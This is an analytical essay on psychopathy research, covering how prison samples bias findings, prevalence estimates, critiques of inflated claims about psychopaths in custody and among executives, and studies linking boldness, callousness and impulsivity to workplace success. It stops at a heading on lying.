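Neither camp would call Marit a psychopath, since the critics see a calm extravert and the defenders see only one of the three traits. But her total score can still be above average. Suppose she is two standard deviations above average in fearless dominance and one below average in self-centred impulsivity. If the two scores count equally and correlate at .05, their sum has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 2 × .05), or 1.45. Her sum is 2 − 1 = 1, which is 0.69 standard deviations above average, so she ranks higher in "psychopathy" than about three quarters of people. Coldheartedness would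 lower her total somewhat if the researchers included it. If a study uses such totals and finds that high scorers perform well under pressure, the result may partly reflect people like Marit. This risk is greatest in jobs that attract bold people, so it matters when psychologists rate US presidents or other leaders for boldness.

Marit fits Lykken's suggestion that "the hero and the psychopath may be twigs on the same genetic branch". *Psychopathy and Pride* explains his theory that fearlessness can lead to heroism or to crime, depending on such things as warm parenting. On that account, fearlessness can cause psychopathy, though it didn't in Marit. But Lykken also expected typical parenting to fail with most fearless children, so bold adults should misbehave noticeably more than others. The correlation of .12 between boldness and antisocial behaviour is weak support for that at best.

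Desmond sells worthless pension plans by email. He sleeps badly, feels sick before every phone call and is sure every knock at the door is the police. He thinks of the pensioners only as income, and when one of them loses her house, he worries whether she kept his letters.

Desmond fits neither traditional type. Berg and colleagues describe primary psychopaths as low in fear and secondary psychopaths as anxious but without a deep-seated lack of remorse, whereas Desmond is anxious and has no remorse. He is easier to place on the PCL-R. Lacking charm and grandiosity lowers his score by at most 4 points out of 40, and he can still score the maximum for callousness, lying and manipulation. Under the triarchic model, he counts as psychopathic if he is also highly disinhibited but not if he is careful, although he cares no more about his victims in that case.

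A definition centred on boldness would therefore exclude Desmond because he is nervous, even though he has no concern for others. It is not obvious that his nerves make him less capable. Fear may make him panic and confess, or it may make him keep the sums small, destroy the records and stop when a bolder man would carry on.

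## How studying prisoners shapes the picture

Desmond, the anxious seller of worthless pensions, will probably be included in psychopathy research only if the police catch him. In *Construct Validity of Psychopathy in a Community Sample*, Salekin, Trobst and Krioukova (2001) complained that researchers had studied criminals almost exclusively, although Cleckley did not consider crime central to the condition. The prisoners studied were also atypical, since most were North American men in medium- and high-security institutions, according to Coid, Yang and colleagues (2009) in *Psychopathy among prisoners in England and Wales*.

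Researchers study prisoners partly for a practical reason. A PCL-R assessment takes about three hours and requires a file on the person. If 1.2 per cent of people outside prison reach the cutoff, a researcher has to assess about 1,700 people to find 20 who do. In an American men's prison, where about 15.7 per cent reach it, the researcher has to assess about 130. Both rates come from Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*.

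Studying prisoners is convenient, but it creates ascertainment bias, which arises when the way researchers find people depends on the traits they want to study. This bias can skew both averages and the correlations between traits.

### Who is missing from the averages

Suppose that 1,000 men have no concern for others, that half of them are reckless and half careful, and that courts imprison 20 per cent of the reckless ones and 2 per cent of the careful ones. The prisons then hold 100 reckless men and 10 careful ones. A psychologist who studies only these prisoners will find that 91 per cent of uncaring men are reckless, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Comparing them with other prisoners removes differences in schooling and drug use, but the study still omits the 490 careful men who were never imprisoned.

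The English and Welsh survey shows how unusual prisoners are. Coid's team had PCL-R ratings for 496 people drawn from the whole prison system in 1997. About three quarters were under 35, and 43 per cent had no educational qualifications. Only 52 came from the professional and managerial classes. They had the lowest average total score, about 10 points, but the highest average on the interpersonal facet. This is weak evidence that psychopathic traits look different in people with more advantages, though these 52 were also prisoners.

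Recruiting from the most secure prisons adds another distortion. In the survey, scores were lowest in open prisons, and 7.7 per cent of the men and 1.9 per cent of the women scored 30 or more. The proportion of men scoring that high was larger in Hare's samples, at 25 per cent of 1,200 Canadian prisoners in 1991 and 15.7 per cent of a larger North American group in 2003. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* reports that only one of 35 men in a German-speaking prison sample reached 30. Some of the gap may arise because the same score means different things in different countries. Cooke and colleagues argued that British researchers should use a lower cutoff, but Bolt, Hare and Neumann concluded that 30 means about the same on both sides of the Atlantic.

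### How selection changes a correlation

Studying only prisoners can also hide a link between two traits if each makes imprisonment more likely. In an invented population of 100,000 men, 60 per cent of the highly psychopathic men have a lower IQ, compared with 50 per cent of the others. A man with a higher IQ who is not highly psychopathic has a 1 per cent chance of prison. Lower IQ adds one percentage point to that chance, and high psychopathy adds three.

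| | Men in the population | Chance of prison | Men in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy, lower IQ | 6,000 | 5% | 300 |
| High psychopathy, higher IQ | 4,000 | 4% | 160 |
| Others, lower IQ | 45,000 | 2% | 900 |
| Others, higher IQ | 45,000 | 1% | 450 |

In prison, 300 of the 460 highly psychopathic men (65 per cent) have a lower IQ, compared with 900 of the 1,350 other prisoners (67 per cent), so the link between psychopathy and lower IQ has vanished. Lower IQ doubles an ordinary man's risk of imprisonment but raises a highly psychopathic man's risk by only a quarter. Imprisonment therefore increases the share of men with a lower IQ more among the ordinary prisoners. A clever man's presence in prison needs some other explanation, and psychopathy is often that explanation. Statisticians call this Berkson's bias, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients.

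The result depends on the two risks adding together. If lower IQ instead doubled everyone's risk, highly psychopathic men with a lower IQ would have an 8 per cent chance of being imprisoned, and 480 of them would be in prison. Then 75 per cent of the psychopathic prisoners and 67 per cent of the others would have a lower IQ, so the link would still appear among prisoners.

The same reasoning works for continuous scores. Suppose that everyone has some overall risk of prison, that it follows a bell curve along with psychopathy and IQ, and that the 1 per cent at highest risk go to prison. The correlation among prisoners is then

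(r − kab) / √((1 − ka²)(1 − kb²))

where r is the correlation in the whole population, a and b are the correlations of psychopathy and IQ with the risk, and k is about 0.9 when selection is this severe. With a = .3, b = −.2 and r = −.07, the result is −.02, so most of the link would disappear.

Prison data show little sign of this effect. The pooled correlation between psychopathy and IQ is about the same in institutions as outside, and in the survey by Coid and colleagues, prisoners with better verbal scores still had lower psychopathy totals. The risks of imprisonment from psychopathy and low IQ may multiply rather than add, or the wider spread of psychopathy scores in prison may offset any weakening of the correlation.

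Selection could matter more for planning, because the best evidence that callous people plan normally comes from the large study of American prisoners. If callousness and poor planning each led to prison, a real link between them might not show up among prisoners. But these men did about as well on the tower test as other people their age, which would be unlikely if being bad at such puzzles greatly raised the risk of prison. The distortion is therefore probably small for puzzle-solving, but it could be much larger for sticking to a plan in daily life, which many of these men had clearly failed to do.

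### What share of psychopaths is in custody

How much the bias matters depends partly on how many people high in psychopathy are in prison at all. The calculation needs only two rates and two population sizes:

share in custody = (rate inside × people inside) / (rate inside × people inside + rate outside × people outside)

In 1997, England and Wales had 59,174 male prisoners and roughly 16.5 million men aged 16 to 64 outside prison. At a rate of 7.7 per cent, about 4,600 of the prisoners would reach the cutoff for psychopathy. Around 2010, the United States had roughly 2.1 million men in prisons and jails and 115 million adult men outside. At 15.7 per cent, about 330,000 of the inmates would reach the cutoff.

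| Rate among men outside prison | Share in custody, England and Wales | Share in custody, United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 36% |
| 1% | 3% | 22% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 4% | 0.7% | 7% |

Raising the outside rate from 0.5 to 4 per cent cuts the English share to about an eighth of its earlier value and the American share to about a fifth. In every row, most highly psychopathic men are out of custody. But the figures are for a single day, and many of the men outside will have been in prison before or will go there later.

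Published estimates of the rate outside prison cover this range and more. Sanz-García and colleagues combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and found a rate of 4.5 per cent, but individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent. Studies using Hare's checklists averaged 1.2 per cent, with an interval from 0 to 3.7, and studies using other methods averaged 5.4 per cent.

Some of the higher figures result from where researchers set the cutoff. Several teams counted people who scored above 65 or 70 on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7 per cent of any population will exceed 65 on its own norms and about 2 per cent will exceed 70, regardless of how psychopathic its members are. Salekin and colleagues took the proportion of points that the PCL-R requires for a diagnosis, applied it to two questionnaires, and classed 11 to 12.5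 per cent of their male students as psychopathic.

The lower rows of the table therefore apply a strict standard inside prison and a loose one outside. A fairer comparison would use a rate of 1 per cent or less outside prison. If that rate were 0.2 per cent, 12 per cent of psychopaths in England and Wales and 59 per cent of those in the United States would be in custody. So by the strictest definition, most American psychopaths could be in custody. But that definition counts crime towards the score. A man with no criminal record will normally score zero for juvenile delinquency, varied offending and breaches of parole, which leaves him at most 34 points out of 40.

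### The claim that 93 per cent are under supervision

In 2011 the neuroscientist Kent Kiehl and the judge Morris Hoffman published a much higher figure. They assumed that just under 1 per cent of American men outside institutions, or about 1,150,000, were psychopaths. They also assumed that 16 per cent of the 6,720,000 men in prison, in jail, on parole or on probation were psychopaths, which gives 1,075,000. Dividing the second number by the first, they concluded that about 93 per cent of adult male psychopaths were in the criminal justice system. The website Psychopathy Is still gives both prevalence rates in *Facts & Figures*.

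The division is faulty because the total of 1,150,000 includes only men outside institutions, while Kiehl and Hoffman count men in prison and jail among the supervised. Sixteen per cent of the 2.1 million men in custody is 336,000. Adding them raises the total to 1,486,000 and lowers the share under supervision to 72 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that men on probation are as psychopathic as men in prison. This is unlikely, because courts usually give probation for less serious offences. The low scores in English open prisons also suggest that the assumption is wrong. If 8 per cent of the men on probation and parole were psychopaths, the share under supervision would be 47 per cent, and "most" would no longer be true.

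The result also depends on the assumed rate of psychopathy outside institutions. If that rate were 4 per cent and Kiehl and Hoffman's other assumptions were unchanged, 22 per cent of psychopaths would be under supervision. If it were 0.5 per cent, only 575,000 psychopaths would live outside institutions. But applying the 16 per cent rate to people on probation or parole gives 739,000 psychopaths in that group alone, so the two rates can't both be right.

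Their broader point holds in a weaker form. Highly psychopathic men are far more common among offenders than among other men, and a large share of those in the United States probably have some contact with the courts. But these rates are not enough to establish that most do. Supervision is also much broader than custody, because it includes men on probation, who may hold jobs and run households.

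### Advertisements, students and surveys

To find psychopathic people outside institutions, the psychologist Cathy Spatz Widom placed a classified advertisement describing the characteristics of psychopathy in a Boston counterculture newspaper (*Methodology for Studying Noninstitutionalized Psychopaths*, 1977). Twenty-three men and five women came forward, with a median age of 25.7. She interviewed them about their lives and gave them personality questionnaires, the Porteus Mazes and a task that required waiting for a reward. They had often been arrested but rarely convicted.

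Salekin's team report that Widom's volunteers could wait for a reward when continued success required it, whereas prisoners high in psychopathy tended not to. They also describe a study by Belmore and Quinsey (1994), who likewise recruited by advertisement. Its 15 psychopathic participants learned from experience during a card game, which prisoners in an earlier experiment had largely failed to do. Salekin's team suggest that psychopaths in the community may weigh advantages and disadvantages better than those in institutions.

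That is possible, but about 43 per cent of Widom's volunteers and 93 per cent of Belmore and Quinsey's had spent time in institutions. Belmore and Quinsey's volunteers therefore did better than prisoners even though they had not avoided prison. They may have been more capable than other ex-prisoners, or people may try harder at a task they have volunteered for.

Recruiting through newspaper advertisements also biases the sample. A volunteer has to see the advertisement, recognise himself in the description, find it appealing and keep an appointment. The most disorganised people may never turn up, and someone with a career and secrets to protect has little reason to.

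Later researchers used the method with the PCL-R itself. *An empirical investigation of psychopathy in a noninstitutionalized and noncriminal sample* (2006) describes 54 people who answered advertisements for a "personality study". Their scores were moderately raised, more so on Factor 1 than on Factor 2, and about 40 per cent reported no contact with the criminal justice system. So cold, manipulative people with milder behavioural problems exist outside prison and are not hard to find, though few of these volunteers can have been extreme cases.

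A researcher could also recruit through temporary employment agencies, on the reasoning that people who keep losing or leaving jobs look for work there. This would reach offenders the police have never caught, but it would favour people with unstable working lives, so it would be a poor way to find someone like Ingrid, the patient landlord.

Universities supply most of the remaining volunteers. Salekin's team argue that students include future lawyers, doctors and managers, and so perhaps some future successful psychopaths. But students are young, and years of exams have already screened out many of the most impulsive people. Students also describe themselves on questionnaires, so dishonest ones can lie.

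Surveys of ordinary households avoid the problem of volunteers, at least in principle. *Prevalence and correlates of psychopathic traits in the household population* (2009) reports results from 638 people in England, Wales and Scotland, assessed with the 12-item version of Hare's checklist. An estimated 0.6 per cent scored 13 or more, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.6. Many researchers treat 13 as a sign of milder psychopathy and require 18 for the full condition, so the rate of full psychopathy would be lower. In this sample, 0.6 per cent is about four people, too few to show how such people live.

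A household survey leaves out anyone who is homeless, in hospital or in prison. Coid and colleagues link psychopathy to homelessness and psychiatric admission, so the people missing from the survey will often be those whose lives have gone worst. The short checklist also doesn't require records, so a fluent liar can more easily get a low score.

Studies that follow a whole group of people over time, like the London study of boys first tested at eight, have a different weakness because they contain few extreme scorers. Exclusions can make this worse. One Canadian study in the review by Sanz-García and colleagues rated 224 men at age 33 but excluded those with antisocial or borderline personality disorder. That rule would remove most men who score 30 or more on the PCL-R, since most people with such scores also meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder.

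### What holds up outside prison

The slightly lower average IQ holds up in samples from the general population, including the London boys, although university students barely show it.

A link between disinhibition and weak self-control probably exists outside prisons too. The pooled analysis of executive function included many studies of people from the community, and people can have weak impulse control without ever being arrested. The severity of the weakness is less certain, because prisons hold the people in whom it has done the most damage.

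The stronger claim, that people high in psychopathy can't wait for a reward or learn from losses, does not hold up well. The evidence for it comes mainly from prisoners, among whom poor self-control is common with or without psychopathy. The evidence against it is also limited, since it comes from only 43 volunteers, many of them former inmates.

None of these samples can show how often indifference to others occurs together with excellent self-control. People with both traits would be scarce in prison, would gain nothing by answering an advertisement, and could pass as kind in a household interview. If they made up one adult in a thousand, Britain would have tens of thousands of them, but a survey of 638 people would probably include none.

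## Successful psychopathy, from unconvicted offenders to executives

Careful people who lack concern for others seldom end up in prison, so some researchers have looked for these "successful psychopaths" among people who are doing well. *On the trail of the elusive successful psychopath* (Smith, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2014) uses the term for people who have the core traits of psychopathy and achieve marked success in at least one area of life. Psychologists who define psychopathy as a harmful disorder call the phrase a contradiction in terms.

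Researchers use the word "success" in at least four senses: avoiding conviction, holding a high position, doing a job well and living well. For example, a finance director might steal from his employer for ten years undetected and rise from clerk to the board, while his staff dread him, his department loses money, he drinks heavily and he has no friends. He would be a success in the first two senses and a failure in the last two. Studies of offenders mostly define success as avoiding conviction. Studies of the workplace use rank, salary or colleagues' ratings, and few studies of either kind assess how a person's life is going as a whole.

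Whether someone counts as a successful psychopath can also depend on when they are assessed. Smith and colleagues describe a Utah millionaire who flew his own aircraft to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake and evacuated children. By 2014 he faced 86 criminal charges, including fraud and money laundering. A researcher would have classed him as successful in 2010 but probably not in 2014.

### Three models

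Psychologists have proposed three models of how someone could have psychopathic traits and still succeed. The table shows an invented prisoner and three invented successful psychopaths, one for each model. The numbers are standard deviations from the average.

| | Callousness | Disinhibition | Boldness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Milder form | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
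| Offset by a protective factor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Different mix of traits | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

According to the differential-severity model, successful psychopaths have a milder form of the condition, so they should score lower than psychopathic prisoners on every trait, including callousness. If this is right, they are poor examples of capable people without concern for others, because they have more concern than the prisoners do.

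According to the moderated-expression model, successful psychopaths have the same traits as strongly as other psychopaths, but something else keeps those traits from ruining their lives, possibly intelligence, good parenting, a privileged background or effective impulse control. The differential-configuration model says that they have a different mix of traits, perhaps with more boldness and conscientiousness and less disinhibition. Ingrid, the patient landlord, fits this description apart from the boldness. Under either of these models, a successful psychopath could be as indifferent to others as any prisoner.

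The models are hard to tell apart when the protective factor is impulse control. Someone with good impulse control is by definition low in disinhibition, so he has a different mix of traits. He also scores lower overall on most psychopathy scales, so he looks like a milder case. *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, which tests the models on pairs of leaders and subordinates, allows for this by adding four hybrids, each combining two or three of the original models.

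### Offenders whom no court has convicted

The people who answered Cathy Widom's newspaper advertisement in Boston had often been arrested but seldom convicted. Smith and colleagues report that 65 per cent of them met criteria for sociopathy, and that several worked as business managers or investment bankers. Most, however, were at the low end of professional achievement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychopath. Successful psychopath*, and were successful mainly in staying out of prison.

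The same article describes a study that recruited men from temporary employment agencies in Los Angeles and compared those with and without convictions. The convicted men scored higher on antisocial behaviour, but also on superficial charm, narcissism and lack of guilt. This supports the idea that unconvicted psychopaths are milder cases, and counts against the popular idea that they stay free because they are more charming than those in prison.

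The best-known study of this kind is Ishikawa and colleagues (2001), *Autonomic stress reactivity and executive functions in successful and unsuccessful criminal psychopaths*. It compared 13 psychopathic offenders without convictions, 16 with convictions and 26 controls, all living in the community. The researchers recorded autonomic reactions (those the body makes without conscious effort, such as a faster heartbeat) during an emotional task. They also gave participants the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and some memory tests, and asked about childhood stress.

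The convicted psychopaths' hearts reacted less to stress than the controls' did. The unconvicted psychopaths' hearts reacted more strongly than those of either other group, and they also did best on the card-sorting test. They had more often grown up with a parent absent, which does not fit well with the idea that good parenting protects people.

A strong reaction to stress could help an offender by warning him of danger in time to back out. This might be why Desmond, the anxious seller of worthless pensions, stays free. If so, avoiding conviction may depend on the opposite of the calm that supposedly helps people succeed at work, and no single theory of "the successful psychopath" would explain both kinds of success.

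The groups were very small, though. With 13 people in one and 16 in the other, the averages have to differ by about 0.77 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for significance, so studies this small tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. The study also compared people at only one point in time. A man who has been through arrest, trial and prison may have become used to stress, so his weak reactions could be a result of conviction rather than a cause.

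In 2010 Yu Gao and Adrian Raine proposed a model of the biology behind psychopathic traits in people outside prison. As *Stability Subtypes of Callous–Unemotional Traits and Conduct Disorder Symptoms and Their Correlates* summarizes it, successful psychopaths have more normal bodily reactions than unsuccessful ones and cognitive control that may even be superior, and these advantages could keep them from antisocial behaviour. The proposal is a version of the moderated-expression model that places the protective factors in the nervous system.

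The same paper reports on adolescents who were persistently callous and unemotional. Some also had persistent conduct problems, such as fighting and stealing, while those with few such problems were less anxious and less prone to hot-tempered aggression. So callousness can persist for years in young people who control their behaviour reasonably well. Their lower anxiety fits poorly with the strong stress reactions of Ishikawa's unconvicted men, although anxiety and heart rate are different measures. The evidence supports the model's claim about cognitive control reasonably well, but its support for the claim about bodily reactions is weaker.

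### Impulse control in young offenders

In *What makes a "successful" psychopath?*, Lasko and Chester (2021) tested whether self-control can grow to compensate for psychopathic traits. They used seven years of follow-up data on 1,354 adolescents whom American courts had found responsible for offences. Those who scored higher in psychopathy at the start improved faster in general impulse control and in holding back aggression. The pattern was stronger among those who reoffended less, whom Lasko and Chester call "successful".

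Researchers quoted by PsyPost (2021) say that successful psychopathic individuals may develop impulse control more quickly than more prosocial peers but ultimately fall short of them. Suppose one boy starts at 40 on a 100-point scale of impulse control and gains 3 points a year, while another starts at 60 and gains 1. After seven years the first has 61 points and the second still leads with 67.

Some of the faster growth could also have causes other than compensation. Impulse control normally improves in adolescence, and those who start lowest have the most room to improve. If some of them first scored unusually low because they were going through a bad few months around their arrest, their later scores would rise anyway.

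"Success" here means only committing fewer new offences. People with better impulse control reoffend less whatever their other traits, so it is unsurprising that the successful group showed more of it. Yet The New Daily's *The upside for psychopaths* (2020) reports that publicity for the study gave the example of a chief executive or a lawyer. The journalist Emma Young quotes the researchers as saying that the findings are "likely to generalise across various forms of 'success'", while PsyPost reports their warning that the results may not apply beyond adolescent offenders. The warning is better founded, because a boy who stops stealing cars has shown only one of the abilities that a lawyer needs.

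### A study of 203 corporate professionals

Evidence about careers has to come from workplaces, but companies seldom give psychologists access. The main study from inside companies is *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010). Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven American companies or American branches of global ones, scored the PCL-R for 203 people whom the companies had chosen for management training. He used his notes from meetings with them and with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates. About 78 per cent were men, the average age was 46, and nearly all had at least a four-year degree.

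Most of the professionals had almost no psychopathic traits. Their average score was 3.6 out of 40, against about 22 for male offenders, and 80 per cent scored 3 or less. But eight people, or 3.9 per cent, scored 30 or more. To compare the professionals with people outside business, Babiak and colleagues multiplied the scores by 24/40 to match the shorter screening version of the checklist. They report that 3 per cent of the professionals reached the equivalent of 30, compared with 0.2 per cent of an American community sample. Multiplying every score by the same number should leave the same eight people above the cutoff, but Babiak and colleagues don't explain why the figure fell from 3.9 to 3 per cent.

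The 3.9 per cent comes from eight cases in 203, so the true rate among people like these could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 8 per cent. The figure also depends on how Babiak handled two items about crime (revoked parole and many kinds of offence). He left them out because they didn't apply to these people, then scaled the remaining 18 items up to 20, so 27 points became 30. If he had scored the two items zero, as a rater normally would for someone with no criminal record, 27 points would have stayed 27, and only the three highest scorers, or 1.5 per cent, would have reached the cutoff.

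Everyone in the sample had done well enough for an employer to invest in them, so the study shows that some people with very high scores get that far, but not that psychopathy helped them. Psychopathy scores had no relation to rank (r = .02) or to whether the company saw someone as having high potential. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, wrongly states that high scorers tended to hold higher executive positions. Of the nine people who scored 25 or more, two were vice-presidents and none was a president or chief executive. About three of the nine would be expected to hold one of these posts if psychopathy made no difference, since 72 of the 203 people in the whole sample did.

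For the companies' own ratings, five to ten people who worked with each participant, usually chosen by him, rated him anonymously on several skills. Most participants also had a recent performance appraisal, normally written by their immediate boss. The table shows how these ratings correlated with psychopathy.

| Rating | Interpersonal | Affective | Lifestyle | Antisocial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
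| Communication | .34 | .27 | .20 | .23 | .33 |
| Creativity | .28 | .24 | .21 | .21 | .27 |
| Strategic thinking | .31 | .20 | .15 | .10 | .30 |
| Leadership skills | .06 | −.06 | −.15 | −.22 | .04 |
| Management style | −.48 | −.48 | −.46 | −.36 | −.49 |
| Team player | −.71 | −.66 | −.58 | −.52 | −.71 |
| Performance appraisal | −.40 | −.40 | −.40 | −.42 | −.41 |

Babiak and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits impressed their coworkers as communicators and thinkers, but managed people badly and got worse appraisals. They suggest that coworkers may mistake a lack of realistic goals for vision, and a lack of emotion for calmness under pressure.

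The rating for strategic thinking bears directly on whether uncaring people plan well, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The study used rank correlations, which depend on the order of people's scores. Four people in five scored between 0 and 3, so much of that order reflects tiny differences among people with hardly any psychopathic traits. When Babiak and colleagues compared the nine highest scorers with everyone else, the nine had better ratings for communication but worse ratings for everything else, including strategic thinking.

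The negative correlations may also be too strong because some of the same people probably supplied both the companies' ratings and the information behind Babiak's scores. The companies collected their ratings separately, but Babiak had talked to bosses, colleagues and subordinates before scoring. A subordinate who hated his manager could give him a low mark as a team player and also tell Babiak stories that raised his score for callousness. Babiak consulted Hare about some of the scores, but no second person scored anyone independently.

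Some companies saw high scorers as future leaders despite bad reviews. During the study, two low scorers lost their jobs for poor performance. Two high scorers were put on probation, one after a conflict with his boss and the other for poor technical work. Both took legal action against their employers and still had their jobs.

### The claim that one executive in five is a psychopath

Headlines in 2016 gave a much higher rate. Based on a survey of 261 senior American executives, CBS News' *Where the psychopaths are* reported that as many as one in five corporate executives are psychopaths, about the same rate as among prisoners.

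The figure came from the doctoral research of Nathan Brooks, an Australian forensic psychologist. A press release from the Australian Psychological Society describes the 261 people as supply-chain management professionals, 21 per cent of whom had what it calls clinically significant levels of psychopathic traits. Brooks had studied about 1,000 people in total, and the rate varied between 3 and 21 per cent, according to The New Daily's *The office psychopath is more common than we thought* (2016). The headlines reported the highest rate and applied it to executives in general, although it came from a single profession.

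A week after that story, Brooks and his supervisor, Katarina Fritzon, published a paper in *Crime Psychology Review* that also suggested the rate among executives could be as high as one in five. The journal retracted it after their university investigated (Retraction Watch, 2018). Fritzon said she had inadvertently paraphrased someone else's dissertation, believing the text to be her student's.

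The paper is therefore no longer a valid source. It was retracted because of the origin of its text, which is not evidence that the 21 per cent was miscounted. But that number was never a good estimate for executives. It describes people in one line of work, and other samples from the same research gave rates as low as 3 per cent. An elevated survey score is also a looser standard than 30 on the PCL-R. Babiak's 3.9 per cent comes from a more demanding assessment of people closer to being executives, and even that may be too high.

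### Becoming a leader and leading well

*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) pooled 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership. It found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they had. In an essay about the results, Landay and Harms add that employees strongly disliked such leaders. Marcus Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

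A weak relation of this sort would change the makeup of a boardroom only slightly. If psychopathy correlated at .10 with a person's chances of rising, both followed bell curves, and the top 5 per cent became leaders, about 3.6 per cent of leaders would score more than two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, compared with about 2.3 per cent of the population. Such high scorers would be about one and a half times as common among leaders as in the population, but still a small minority.

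Landay and Harms also found signs that people with very high or very low psychopathy scores lead less well than those in between. They suggest that a moderately high scorer is bold enough to decide when other people hesitate. But the best level need not be high. If scores follow a bell curve and effectiveness falls equally on both sides of the best level, a weak negative relation overall puts that level slightly below average. Real psychopathy scores bunch near zero with a long tail of high scores, which could move the best level somewhat above average. The finding gives no reason to think that a strongly psychopathic person makes a good leader.

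The results also differed by sex. Men with psychopathic tendencies were more likely to become leaders, while women with them were rated less effective. Landay and Harms see a double standard, in which colleagues tolerate or reward behaviour in men that they punish in women. If they are right, part of the success these studies measure comes from other people's indulgence and is weak evidence of the leader's own ability.

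### Boldness in presidents and rescuers

Some researchers have studied boldness by itself. In 2012 Lilienfeld and his colleagues asked 121 presidential biographers and other experts to rate the personalities of 42 US presidents, up to George W. Bush, as they were before taking office. From these ratings the researchers estimated each president's psychopathic traits, using formulas that predict them from ordinary traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. They compared the estimates with polls of historians and with facts about each presidency.

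Smith and colleagues report that bolder presidents had better ratings for overall performance, leadership, persuasiveness and communication. They won more landslides and initiated more legislation, and more people tried to assassinate them. Theodore Roosevelt had the highest score for boldness, and his successor William Howard Taft the lowest.

Hindsight is the main problem with these ratings. A biographer who knows how Roosevelt's presidency turned out will find it hard to judge the young Roosevelt without being influenced by that knowledge. The sample could not have been larger, but with only 42 presidents, a correlation has to reach about .30 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The boldness scores also come from ordinary personality traits, so the result may mean only that outgoing, unworried people make effective presidents.

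It is even weaker evidence about concern for others, since boldness has almost no relation to empathy. Other research by Smith and her colleagues suggests that bold people may be somewhat more helpful than average. The researchers asked people how often they had done things such as give CPR to someone who had collapsed, stop for a stranded motorist or break up a fight. Of the psychopathic traits measured, boldness had the strongest links with these acts and with kindness to strangers. Police officers and firefighters, who resemble Marit, the mountain rescuer, also score higher on boldness than prisoners do.

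### Callousness, boldness and pay

To find out which psychopathic trait brings success, researchers have to measure callousness separately from the others. *Do psychopathic traits predict professional success?* (Eisenbarth, Hart and Sedikides, 2018) did this with 439 people in full-time work in Britain, recruited online. Participants completed a 40-item version of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and reported their salary, promotions and signs of standing such as a private office, a company car and the number of people they supervised. The researchers combined these into a score for material success. They also asked how satisfied participants were with their career, promotions and pay, which comes a little closer to measuring whether they live well.

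| | Professional satisfaction | Material success |
|---|---|---|
| Boldness (fearless dominance) | .12 | .15 |
| Self-centred impulsivity | −.13 | −.01 |
| Coldheartedness | −.05 | .00 |
| Total psychopathy | −.03 | .09 |
| Extraversion | .14 | .21 |

In a study of 439 people, coldhearted people were neither more nor less successful than others. The margin of error around a correlation of zero was about .09 in either direction, so the study could have missed a small effect but not a large one. Its measure of material success was crude, so the true correlation could be somewhat larger. Allowing for error in measuring both coldheartedness and success, it could be as high as about .16, which would still account for less than 3 per cent of the differences in success between people.

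Bolder people were slightly more successful, but the link disappeared when the researchers controlled for sex, time in the job, extraversion and other ordinary personality traits. Extraversion was then the only personality trait that predicted material success. Eisenbarth and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, because removing extraversion from boldness removes much of what boldness is. Whether boldness or extraversion explains the gain, indifference to other people does not.

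Workplace research with more independent measures has found similar results. Eisenbarth and colleagues cite a study in which other people rated the participants' behaviour and performance at work. Self-centred impulsivity was associated with worse ratings, while boldness and coldheartedness were unrelated to them. In *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace*, Smith (2013) found that, among 312 people, boldness was associated with holding more leadership positions and with better leadership styles. In Babiak's data, callous people had poor appraisals, but once the researchers controlled for the overlap between the four facets, the interpersonal facet predicted both the charisma and the poor performance, and the affective facet predicted neither. That analysis is fragile because the facets were closely correlated and few people had high scores.

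Studies of total psychopathy scores have mostly found that people with higher scores do no better than others or do worse. According to Eisenbarth and colleagues, a large American survey linked psychopathic traits to lower household income, and a survey of employees found no relation with salary or leadership position but slightly lower career satisfaction. In 2008 Simone Ullrich, David Farrington and Jeremy Coid measured status and wealth among the London men whom researchers had followed since boyhood, using social class, income, home ownership, the number of rooms at home and whether a man supervised others. Men with more psychopathic traits did worse overall. Impulsive and antisocial traits accounted for the link, while traits resembling boldness predicted neither success nor failure.

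The gains, where they exist, go to bold people and probably to outgoing people in general, while the losses go mainly to impulsive people. Callousness has no clear effect on pay or rank, and it doesn't seem to stop people from holding an ordinary job and earning an ordinary salary.

The second conclusion depends on who took part. Eisenbarth and colleagues recruited only full-time workers, which excluded anyone who had lost a job because of their coldness and anyone rich enough to have stopped working. Most studies of pay also measure personality and income at the same time, so they can't show whether boldness leads to promotion or the reverse. Eisenbarth and colleagues call for research that follows workers over several years and includes their colleagues' views. To find people like Ingrid, such a study would also have to report separately on the few who combine very high coldheartedness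 with very low impulsivity.

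## Skill at lying, manipulation and bargaining

Callousness seems to have little effect on pay or rank, but many writers credit psychopaths with an unusual talent for deceiving people. The PCL-R may encourage this belief because it has items for pathological lying and for conning and manipulating others. Those items record that a person lies a great deal, not that they lie well. Raters learn about the lies partly from the person's file, and a prisoner's file contains only the lies that somebody discovered.

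Being "good at lying" can mean lying often, lying without discomfort, lying undetected, or getting what one wants by lying. Desmond sells worthless pensions by phone. He lies every working day and makes a living from it, and the police have never caught him, but he feels sick before each call. A man who tells strangers in a bar that he used to fly fighter jets may lie as often as Desmond and enjoy it much more, but few people believe him and he gains nothing when they do.

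### How often high scorers lie

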